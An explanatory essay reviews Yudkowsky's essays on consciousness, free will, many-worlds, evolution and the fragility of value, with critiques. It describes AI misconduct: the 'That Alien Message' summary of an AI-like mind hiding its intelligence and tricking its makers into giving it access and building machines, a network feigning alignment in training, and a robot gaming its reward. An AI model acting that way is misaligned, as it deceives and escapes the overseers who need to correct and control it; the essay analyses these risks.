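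Some academic philosophers take a similar approach to consciousness. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers discusses physicalists who try to explain why people find a gap between brains and experience, without closing the gap itself. The study *Zombie Intuitions* examines why people feel that zombies are possible. Yudkowsky said he did not know how consciousness worked and expected that part of the answer would be learning to ask a better question.

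### Free will

Eliezer Yudkowsky set his readers free will as an exercise, treating it as one of the easier puzzles. He asked them to describe, step by step, the mental process that produces the debate, without arguing for either side. LessWrong's page *free will* accordingly defines free will as the sensation of having many possible choices and being able to decide among them.

Yudkowsky gave part of his own answer three months later in *Thou Art Physics*. When people hear that physics determines the future, they picture "Me" and "Physics" as two causes competing to control it. If physics determines everything, the person seems to have nothing left to do. He thought it was a mistake to treat the two as separate, because a person is part of physics. Physics determines what someone does tomorrow partly through that person's own thoughts and wishes.

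A chess program can illustrate where the sense of open options might come from. It considers many legal moves, works out what would follow from each and plays the one it rates highest. The program is deterministic, so it was always going to play that move. But it has to compare the moves to find the best one, and until then it has to treat them all as available. On Yudkowsky's account, the feeling of freedom is what this kind of search is like for the mind doing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Gary Drescher had given similar accounts before him.

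Yudkowsky's conclusion is close to compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if physics determines everything they do. In the 2020 survey, 59% of philosophers favoured it. Compatibilists usually argue for a meaning of "free" that fits with determinism, such as acting on one's own reasons without coercion. Yudkowsky tried to explain why anyone sees a conflict. He also went a little further than compatibilism, arguing that choice needs some determinism, since people could not control their actions if their decisions did not reliably produce them.

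However, explaining a belief does not settle whether it is true. A neuroscientist could describe every step by which the brain produces the belief that there is a cup on the table, and the belief could still be true. In the survey, 19% of philosophers favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. A libertarian can accept everything about the chess program and reply that real freedom needs more than one possible future. Explaining the feeling of freedom counts against libertarianism only if people would have the same feeling without such freedom, because the feeling would then be poor evidence that they have it. The explanation also leaves open the ethical question of whether people deserve blame for actions that physics determined.

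### What the argument about AI needs

The important claim for the argument about AI is that physical machines can do what intelligent people do. Chalmers's zombie argument is compatible with this claim, since his zombie twin reasons, plans and writes books as well as he does, despite having no experiences. Chalmers also sees good reason to think that neural or computational mechanisms can perform every function on his list of easy problems. An interactionist could object that human thought depends on something nonphysical that machines lack. The physicist Roger Penrose objected instead that brains rely on undiscovered physics. Even if either were right about brains, a machine might achieve the same abilities in another way.

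The argument also depends on the claim, which Yudkowsky developed in "Ghosts in the Machine", that no inner spirit will correct a badly written program. This claim, too, does not depend on his attack on Chalmers. If experience had no physical effects, it could not change what a program does, and even if it did have effects, there would be no reason to expect it to push a machine toward human morality. Yudkowsky argued at the end of the essay on lookup tables that most possible AI designs would not behave morally, so anyone who expects a particular AI to do so should be able to say what in its design, or in the way people chose that design, would make it behave morally.

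A machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous. A paperclip maximizer's zombie twin, physically identical but without consciousness, would take the same steel and electricity to make paperclips. Consciousness matters more for judging what an AI does. For example, the simulations it runs might be able to suffer, a worry Yudkowsky discussed in "Nonperson Predicates".

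## Quantum physics as a test of reasoning ahead of experiment

In the spring of 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on quantum mechanics. He argued that many physicists had misunderstood their own equations, and that anyone who reasoned by Bayes's theorem would have found the right interpretation without waiting for a new experiment. If he was right, a machine that reasoned better than people could work out a great deal about the world before testing anything.

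### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to each thing a particle might do. In an example from the essay *Collapse Postulates*, a photon has an amplitude of (−1/3)i for absorption. Squaring the size of the amplitude gives the probability, 1/9, so about 111 of 1,000 such photons should be absorbed. This step from amplitudes to probabilities is called the Born rule, after the physicist Max Born.

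Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel. If a photon can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, the total is zero and the photon never arrives. Yet blocking either route lets some photons arrive. This makes it hard to maintain that each photon takes only one route and is unaffected by the other.

The full set of amplitudes is the wavefunction, and it changes over time according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. The equation is linear, which means that a sum of two starting states leads to the sum of their two outcomes. Suppose an atom is in a combination of two states, one on the left and one on the right, and a person uses a sensor to find out where it is. Yudkowsky worked through this case in *The Born Probabilities*. In simplified form, the equation gives:

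(atom left + atom right) × sensor blank × person waiting → (atom left × sensor reads left × person sees left) + (atom right × sensor reads right × person sees right)

The resulting wavefunction contains a person who sees the atom on the left and a person who sees it on the right, but anyone who does the experiment sees the atom in only one place. This conflict is the measurement problem. The usual textbook answer is the collapse postulate, which holds that a measurement makes all but one part of the wavefunction vanish. The postulate belongs to the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose set of ideas from Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg.

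In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping Schrödinger's equation and dropping the collapse, which became known as the many-worlds interpretation. On his view, both parts of the result are real, and each contains a person who sees one outcome. The two parts soon stop affecting each other noticeably because the surrounding air and light also end up in different states, a process physicists call decoherence.

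### The argument for deciding without an experiment

Yudkowsky complained in *Collapse Postulates* that a physical collapse would be the only random process in physics and the only one whose influence travels faster than light. No experiment had supported it, and physicists kept observing quantum behaviour in larger and larger systems. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, he compared the choice of whether to accept collapse to a philosophers' puzzle about emeralds. All the emeralds seen so far fit both the rule that emeralds are green and the rule that they look green until a certain date and blue afterwards. People rightly prefer the first rule, and he thought they should similarly prefer laws that hold for both small and large things.

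The Bayesian version of this argument uses the measure of simplicity described earlier, the length of a computer program. If many-worlds and collapse predict the same observations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and only the priors matter. If collapse takes k extra bits to describe, the odds are

many-worlds : collapse = 2^k : 1.

If collapse took twenty more bits to describe than many-worlds, many-worlds would be about a million times more probable. The unseen worlds don't count against it, because a short program can produce a very long output.

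In *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, Yudkowsky explained that physicists who rejected many-worlds were obeying the rules of science, which require a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test. Many-worlds made no new prediction that anyone could easily check. He thought the rules existed for a good reason, since without them people could add angels to every theory just because angels seemed elegant. But he wanted a case where the rules gave the wrong answer, so that readers would face "a nice, sharp dilemma between rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity".

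*Faster Than Science* argues more generally that scientists already have to reason ahead of experiments, because someone must choose which ideas to test. Suppose the right answer is one of the 4 billion equations that fit into 32 bits. If each bit of evidence doubles the odds, raising that equation's probability from one in 4 billion to 10% takes nearly 29 bits, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes only about six more. A scientist with good grounds for proposing the right equation therefore has most of the necessary evidence before the experiment begins.

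Yudkowsky also thought that scientific communities waste evidence. If a bad argument persuades people, it takes an extra good argument to persuade them back.

Yudkowsky's model of a better reasoner was Albert Einstein. *Einstein's Speed* describes how Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed room should not be able to tell whether the room or the rest of the universe is accelerating. He then looked for the simplest theory of gravity with this property and arrived at general relativity, which turned out to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein got there without making a mistake that new evidence had to correct.

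Einstein's own record of reasoning ahead of experiment was mixed. In 1913 he and Michele Besso used an early version of general relativity to calculate the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. They got 18 arcseconds per century instead of the observed 43, and Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. He was less successful with quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky credited him with winning his argument with Bohr about whether God plays dice, since nothing in many-worlds happens by chance. But Einstein also hoped for a theory in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Experiments on pairs of linked particles have since ruled out any such theory in which each measurement has a single result.

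Yudkowsky warned that such examples are selective. People remember the scientists who reached the truth first, often with the least evidence, and forget most of those who reasoned from an armchair and got it wrong. The calculation with 4 billion equations has the same limitation, because it describes someone who has found the right equation, and someone with a wrong one can feel just as sure.

### Is many-worlds really simpler?

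Yudkowsky acknowledged one large gap in the essays, which do not explain how the Born rule fits with many-worlds. If the rule gives the two possible results of a measurement probabilities of 90% and 10%, both still happen under many-worlds, and a different person sees each one. It is then unclear what has a 90% chance, since counting the two people would suggest 50%. "I don't know. It's an open problem", Yudkowsky wrote in *The Born Probabilities*. He found the rule especially troubling because it squares amplitudes, while everything else in quantum mechanics is linear.

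Yudkowsky put some hope in an idea that Hanson (2003), in *When Worlds Collide*, called "mangled worlds". Parts of the wavefunction never fully separate. Hanson suggested that larger worlds therefore disrupt the smallest ones so badly that nobody in them can go on observing anything, and that counting the surviving worlds gives the Born rule. Yudkowsky thought the idea had a less than 50% chance of being right, and someone who appears to be Hanson replied that the chance was a quarter or a third. Another reader objected that worlds separate gradually, so there is no definite number of them to count.

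This gap weakens the argument from program length. A theory has to predict what people observe, so a program that calculates the wavefunction also needs instructions for getting from the wavefunction to one person's experience, with the right probabilities. Collapse theories already include such instructions. The many-worlds program may still be shorter, because it doesn't need a rule about when collapse happens, but nobody has written out both programs and compared their lengths.

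Yudkowsky also treated the choice as mainly between many-worlds and collapse. A reader commenting on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* asked about pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed in 1952. In this theory, a particle always has a definite position and the wavefunction guides it. Some supporters of many-worlds reply that the guiding wave still contains all the other worlds, so the particle is unnecessary. Valentini (2008) answered in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory* that this criticism fails to take the theory on its own terms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects instead, in *Interpretive cards*, that many other rules for guiding the particle could give the same predictions, so there seems to be no way to find out which is right.

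Spontaneous-collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation so that the wavefunction sometimes collapses by itself, more often when many particles are involved. They give an exact rule for when collapse happens, and their predictions differ from those of many-worlds. No experiment has found these differences so far, but experiments can test for them, so people don't have to choose between the theories on simplicity alone.

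In epistemic interpretations, the wavefunction describes what someone knows. Collapse is then just a person learning something, and most of Yudkowsky's complaints about a strange physical process no longer apply. One version, QBism, began as "quantum Bayesianism", so not everyone committed to Bayes ends up at many-worlds. The drawback is that some of these interpretations do not describe a world that is the same for every observer.

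### What physicists think

The journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers for the largest survey yet of opinion on the subject, and 1,101 responded. Gibney (2025) reported their answers in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*

| Preferred interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Pilot wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
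| Relational (a type of epistemic view) | 4% |
| Other answers or none | about 17% |

Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful. The survey wrongly grouped many-worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories, though only three people wrote in to say they preferred the latter. Since fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, the figures may not represent physicists as a whole.

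At the start of his series, Yudkowsky warned readers that some scientists disputed his realist view of quantum mechanics, but called it "probably the majority view among theoretical physicists". In *Nature*'s survey, 36% of respondents said the wavefunction represents something real, 47% called it a tool for making predictions, and 8% said it describes subjective beliefs.

He also believed that many-worlds was slowly winning and joked, echoing Max Planck, that science depends on the good taste of graduate students. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down the same survey by career stage and found a wide range of views in every generation, though if he was right, younger physicists should be closer to agreement.

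A vote can't settle which interpretation is true, and Copenhagen's popularity is weak evidence for it. Researchers in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory were the least likely to choose it, at 20%, and some of Gibney's interviewees thought that its supporters had never examined it. Many-worlds also has distinguished defenders, including the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who compares its critics to people who refused to believe that the Earth goes round the sun. Aaronson rejects that comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. The science writer Philip Ball went further and called the interpretation incoherent in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation Has Many Problems* (2018).

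The disagreement does show that Yudkowsky picked a poor example. He chose physics because he thought the issue was clear-cut, but most of his readers could not check the argument, and the specialists who could check it disagree. He has a good case against a vaguely specified physical collapse, but a much weaker one that a competent reasoner must accept many-worlds. *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, a later LessWrong post, proposed listing the lessons about reasoning the series was meant to teach and finding a substitute for each of its arguments.

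### The charge of being against science

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused the LessWrong community of being "against scientific rationality", citing mostly Yudkowsky's essays. He accepted many-worlds as a reasonable position, but objected that while an ideal reasoner might not need the rules of science, people are not ideal reasoners. He compared dropping the rules to abolishing the police because Superman, if he existed, could do their job. He also argued that progress is often slow because the problems are hard, and that a person who wants to cure cancer needs cell biology much more than probability theory.

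Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015). Hallquist had complained that Yudkowsky did not send readers to other points of view. Alexander quoted the warning from the first essay and a comment in which Yudkowsky told people to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. Alexander agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident and said he himself knew nothing about quantum mechanics.

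Alexander's main argument was that science needs additional tools. A well-conducted review of experiments on psychic powers had found an effect that chance would produce less than once in eight billion tries. He thought a scientist who looked only at the experiments would have to accept the effect, while a Bayesian could answer that psychic powers were so improbable to begin with that even this evidence was not enough. He also saw a practical need for such tools as a trainee psychiatrist, because two of the leading specialists in his state gave him opposite answers about treatments, and his patients could not wait fifty years for better studies.

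This answers the accusation that the essays are hostile to science, but not Hallquist's doubt about how far people can reason without it. Psychic powers are improbable largely because they conflict with physics that experiments have repeatedly confirmed, which gives a Bayesian a solid prior against them. The quantum example has no such prior. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a former member complained more harshly that the essays had taught people by example to think without empirical evidence.

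### Relativity from a falling apple

*That Alien Message*, published later in May 2008, is a short story about how much a better reasoner could learn from very little. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as clever as Einstein are common. One night the stars start to flicker, one each second, and after about seven weeks they have transmitted 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow.

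The people of this Earth discover that the pictures show objects in a world with five dimensions, and they gradually work out its physics. They conclude that they are living in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens. They hide how clever they are, talk the aliens into giving them access to the alien internet, and trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The time between the first conversation and this point is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the aliens for its makers.

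Yudkowsky claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He said it might guess general relativity from a single frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. He pointed out that each bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 4,194,304 bits could in principle single out one possibility from 2^4,194,304.

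That limit applies only if every bit adds new information. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in detail that video of a falling apple falls far short of this. Neighbouring pixels mostly contain the same information, and once a few frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the next thousand add almost nothing. A better camera would not help much.

The frames also fit many different laws. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To propose Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume an invisible object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10^-12 newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory,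 Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that kept out the wind.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections from relativity are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to record. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity.

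Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on what he meant by considering a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction covers every computable theory, so it gives general relativity some tiny probability before the first frame arrives. If he meant only this, he was right, but the claim hardly depends on seeing the apple fall. If he meant that the frames would make relativity a serious candidate, titotal's objections are convincing. The frames would lack an important clue that Einstein had, that objects of different weights fall in the same way, because a video does not show how much anything weighs.

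Observation plays a larger role in the story than its moral suggests, because thinking reduces the possibilities to a few but it takes new data to choose between them. After years of study, two theories of the first picture remain, and the most brilliant students cannot improve on either. The first 128 bits of the second picture eliminate one of them, and the third picture forces a major change to the physics built on the other.

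### How far thought can replace experiment

AI has shown how much reasoning can achieve in mathematics, where no experiment is needed. In 2026, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A system that searches for proofs can be useful even if most of its attempts fail, because a correct proof is usually much easier to check than to find. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

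These results support Yudkowsky's view that human experts are far from the limit of what reasoning can do. They are weaker evidence that physics could be learned from a webcam, because a mathematician starts with all the information a proof requires.

Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory sciences can take months. If AI makes it quicker to think of hypotheses but not to test them, untested hypotheses will pile up and testing will limit the pace of research. But a much more capable AI might propose fewer hypotheses and be right more often, which would leave less to test.

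A real superintelligence would also have far more than three frames of video. It could read the results of centuries of experiments, and might find laws in them that people had missed. titotal agreed that an AI could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same information. But if nobody had made a measurement the AI needed, it would have to make it or get someone else to, and some measurements take a long time however clever the experimenter is. The tiny machines in Yudkowsky's story work because the humans have read the aliens' physics papers and spent a very long time simulating the engineering. A real AI might need many rounds of trial and error to get such machines to work. This could slow it down and give people a chance to notice, but it would not stop an AI with access to a laboratory.

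## Evolution, morality and the claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to deduce the laws of physics from webcam footage would not acquire kind goals in the process. He traced human goals to a particular evolutionary history, which an AI would not share. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception. He took this as proof that a process can optimize for one thing and create minds that want something else.

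### How people came to want so many things

Biologists measure a gene's success by inclusive fitness, which counts the copies that relatives pass on as well as those in a person's own children. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose title adapts a line from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, explains why people do not pursue inclusive fitness. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them had more surviving children. People still have those tastes, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find, and eating too much of it does harm. Someone who deliberately set out to spread their genes would eat a biscuit only if they were starving.

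*Thou Art Godshatter*, which Yudkowsky posted two days later, asks why evolution did not simply produce people with that single aim. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they knew that starving people have no children. They would not need a drive to be curious. If idle investigation is often useful, knowing this would be reason enough to investigate.

The difficulty is that such a person would have to know a great deal. Nobody had the idea of natural selection until the nineteenth century. An animal cannot work out that eating fruit in autumn will give it fat for the winter, a mate in spring and offspring in summer, but it can have a brain that finds fruit delicious. When human ancestors became able to make general plans, they planned how to get what their brains already rewarded. Rebuilding the system around fitness would have taken far more simultaneous changes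 than natural selection can make. Yudkowsky wrote, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". He was glad, because the alternative was a universe full of efficient replicators.

### Whether evolution is a guide to AI training

Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it does well on some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how this could go wrong in the way evolution did. A trained network might itself become an optimizer with its own goal. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a measure that captures what the developers want, and inner alignment is that of getting the network's own goal to match the measure.

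Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that wants to sweep dusty floors. In training it does as well as a robot that wants floors to be clean, but later it finds that it can tip the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again. Training depends only on the robots' behavior, so it cannot distinguish between them until they behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues also warned that a network that understood its situation might behave well during training to protect a goal different from the intended one.

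Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argued in 2023 that evolution reveals almost nothing about how hard this problem is. He compared three levels of learning in people and machines:

| What it does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genes | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
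| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network |

Natural selection works almost entirely on genes, because children do not inherit their parents' knowledge or habits, whereas training an AI changes its weights directly. Pope therefore objected to treating modern life as a test of minds that evolution trained in the Stone Age. A modern person is a new learner, with similar genes, who grew up in different surroundings.

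Pope argued that people like ice cream because they eat some, their brains reward them, and they want more. His lesson for developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this is not easy, since developers often use reward systems that are themselves trained and that nobody fully understands. Pope also pointed out that evolution could not have made early humans want inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems that learn from human writing do acquire concepts of human values.

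This last point is a real difference, although a system can understand honesty without having honesty as a goal. Pope's advice about rewards is less reassuring. Natural selection and AI training both keep whatever performed well, regardless of why. Developers can withhold rewards only for bad actions that come up in training and they recognize as bad. Contraception was unavailable for most of human evolution, and a very capable AI would likewise have many options that never came up in its training.

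Even for human genes, the mismatch has not been a disaster so far, since there are more than eight billion people. But in more than half of all countries, women now have too few children on average to keep the population steady. Evolution is only one example of a learning process, and an unusual one. It shows that inner misalignment can happen, but not how likely it is when developers can choose the training, test the results and start again.

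### Arguments that move some minds and not others

Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument could persuade every possible mind. He was replying to the hope, which many people hold, that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. A mind is a physical system, so for any system that agrees with an argument, someone could build another that disagrees. He illustrated this with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when a mind accepts an argument, and a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor beneath it at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts.

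The same is true of beliefs about facts. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Bayes's theorem with a common choice of prior gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball will be red. A mind with a stranger prior could apply the same theorem and get 2/7. Yudkowsky thought that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, because nothing would remain that could be persuaded.

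Some readers took this as a refutation of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A later LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, explains that it is not, since arithmetic isn't a matter of opinion even though some possible minds would reject it.

Arithmetic and morality still differ in practice. One reader described a mind that wants to live, knows that a drink is poisonous, and concludes that it should drink it. Such a mind will not last long, so minds that survive will tend to agree about logic and how the world works. A paperclip maximizer that ignores morality makes no comparable mistake, because cruelty need not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

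A moral realist can therefore share Yudkowsky's worry if they accept that a machine might know the moral facts and not care. His opponents on this point are philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who hold that any fully rational agent would be moved by morality. The example of the grey man does not refute them, since they can deny that the mind it describes is fully rational. But developers would then need to know that their AI was rational in this demanding sense, and not just capable.

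### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky set out his own theory in *The Meaning of Right* in July 2008. He began with a child on a railway track. If it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. A simple planning machine could follow the same chain by labelling every action that leads to the child's survival.

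He argued that in people the label "right" stands for a much longer test. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether the result is just, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Nobody can write the whole test down, because people use it without being able to inspect it.

He compared rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. If 17 objects are divided into groups of five, two are left over. Someone whose brain did this calculation unconsciously might see a quality of "twoness" in the objects. The objects have no such quality, but it is still a fact that the remainder is two.

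On this theory, the moral standard stays fixed even if a person's desires change. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but killing would still be wrong, because by "right" he means the standard he has now.

In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, he imagined a species that cares above all about making heaps of the correct size. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and later generations scattered it in shame. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct, until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. He never states the rule, but a reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. The heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

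The pebble-sorters are not worried about AI. They assume that a superintelligence would never make anything as stupid as a heap of 8, because smarter creatures have always made better heaps. They think that even if its builders had told it to make heaps of 91, it would see the mistake and rewrite its goal.

One reader objected that a superintelligence would easily discover the rule about primes, so an AI with the goal of making "correct" heaps would make them properly. This is true, but the builders would have to give it that goal. An AI with the goal of making heaps of 91 could also discover the rule, but would have no reason to follow it.

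### Related theories and objections

Philosophers had proposed similar theories before. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral words get their meaning from their place in "folk morality", the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. On this view, an act is right if it has whatever property fills the role of rightness in that network. Ideal-advisor theories, which Peter Railton and others developed, define what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Yudkowsky's theory resembles moral functionalism in tying "right" to a complicated standard that people already use, and resembles ideal-advisor theories in taking into account arguments that people have not yet heard.

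One objection to all such theories comes from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that goodness cannot be the same as any natural property because, whatever the property, people can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. Yudkowsky answered that the question seems open because people cannot see their own standard in full. If they could, asking whether that standard was right would be like asking whether 4 equals 4. Other philosophers point out that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is.

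Commenters on *The Meaning of Right* found other problems. One called it "another type of anti-realist relativism" and asked why anyone should choose morality number 8472, Yudkowsky's, over number 11283. Yudkowsky replied that the "should" in this question must already refer to some standard. The reply is consistent, but a pebble-sorter could defend prime numbers the same way. A realist wants a reason to think that humans are right and the pebble-sorters wrong, beyond the fact that "right" is a human word. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not give one. He differed from ordinary relativists in denying that an act becomes right for someone because they or their society approve of it.

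Disagreement between people is a more serious difficulty. Several readers pointed out that two people may have different standards. When one says that an act is right and the other says it is wrong, both statements could then be true, because they are about different things. Yet the two people would surely think they were disagreeing. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a similar objection to other naturalistic theories. They imagined a second Earth where people use "right" to guide their actions just as people do here, but by a different standard, and thought it obvious that the two populations would disagree about morality.

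Yudkowsky answered that humans have very similar brains, so most of their moral disputes probably come from mistakes about facts or from arguments they have not heard. If three people find a pie, the idea of equal shares will occur to all of them. He allowed that a psychopath might insist on the whole pie and never be persuaded. The essay leaves open the empirical question of how often this happens among ordinary people. His theory works well for the pebble-sorters, who seem to be talking about something other than morality, and less well for humans with different moral outlooks.

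### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write down the human standard, programmers cannot copy it into a machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already suggested a way round this. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared. Yudkowsky added a note to the text saying that it had stayed current for only two days.

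In his simplest example, a person wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine that knew this would hand over box B. Extending the idea to moral beliefs is much harder. People might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. In criticizing ideal-advisor theories, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati also doubted that one advisor could fairly compare very different lives. Someone who had experienced all of them would no longer know what it was like to live one without knowing the others.

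The proposal also relies on wide agreement, because the AI would have little to act on where people's wishes conflict. Nearly everyone's improved self would presumably object to being turned into paperclips, but one reader asked whether a petty thief's improved self would agree to give back a stolen iPod.

The largest practical problem is getting the AI to adopt this goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated goal. It describes the goal but does not explain how to make an AI adopt it.

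### What happens when one value is missing

*Value is Fragile* adds the claim that a mind with almost all human values could still ruin the future by lacking one. Its examples include a mind that never gets bored, and a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real.

Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. He said he did not know whether such a machine was possible.

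He did not need the future to look human and was happy to imagine strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thought that even this liking for variety was a human preference. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to create variety, and nothing else in the universe would provide it.

Yudkowsky argued that an agent that tries new things only in order to succeed will explore a great deal at first and almost never later, whereas people go on wanting new songs after finding one they love. He was answering the objection that almost any agent would be curious, since it has to learn in order to succeed. He used a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and does not know which is which. The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins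 published a result in 1985 which implies that an efficient learner will eventually choose the worse action very rarely, in this case roughly 700 times in a million choices and 1,000 times in a billion.

This works for an agent in a world that stays the same, but exploring remains useful if the world keeps changing or rivals keep inventing new strategies. One reader argued that human values are close to those any successful agent would need, because competition shaped people too. Competition might well lead AIs to keep something like science and invention, but they would have much less use for jokes or for enjoying what they discovered. If a single AI won control of everything, as Yudkowsky expected, even its curiosity could fade once it had learned enough.

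### How exact do values have to be?

All of these examples remove something entirely. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that this is an unusual way for values to be slightly wrong. A program that learns to draw faces from photographs makes many small errors, but it does not usually leave out a whole feature, such as the nose.

Yudkowsky has also claimed more broadly that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, small changes to it would quickly destroy its value. The best argument Carlsmith found for this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) was a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people aim for it. A slightly wrong set of values may match the correct set in familiar situations. But an extremely powerful optimizer searches far beyond those situations, and the outcome that scores highest on the wrong values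 may be no better than a random one by the correct values.

The result depends on the kind of error. Suppose that an outcome's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and that the value and the error follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread. Among outcomes with a given score, the true value is then half the score on average. Searching harder for high scores still finds better outcomes, but their true value rises on average by only half as much as their score. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, however, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the outcomes with those scores are no better than average. Carlsmith thought that supporters of fragility had not yet explained when and why the two sets of values would diverge.

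He also noticed that nothing in the argument is specific to machines, so it should apply between people too. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with a life inside a convincing simulation. A future built on their values would be nearly worthless by the standard of *Value is Fragile*. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, about most everyday choices. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

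Taken far enough, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a book has changed their mind. Carlsmith did not accept this, and thought a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. Humans resemble one another much more than they would resemble an AI, so fragility could be a serious problem if an AI shapes the future but a mild one if people do. But nobody has measured how much similarity is enough. The argument also assumes that someone will optimize the whole future extremely hard.

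### Refusing to take over

In a late 2025 essay, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith argued that a safe AI does not need perfect values. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing long-term goals with enormous power would ruin the future if those goals were slightly wrong. He concluded that developers should not try to build such an AI, and should aim instead for one that follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people, resist being shut down or seize control.

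Such refusals depend on judging actions instead of ranking possible futures. A person who will not lie checks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, does not make it, even if telling one lie now would save them from telling five later. Carlsmith compared judging an action to recognizing a cat in a new photograph, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. He also imagined an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few strange cases. The AI would still be safe if schmonesty and honesty agreed in every dangerous situation it met.

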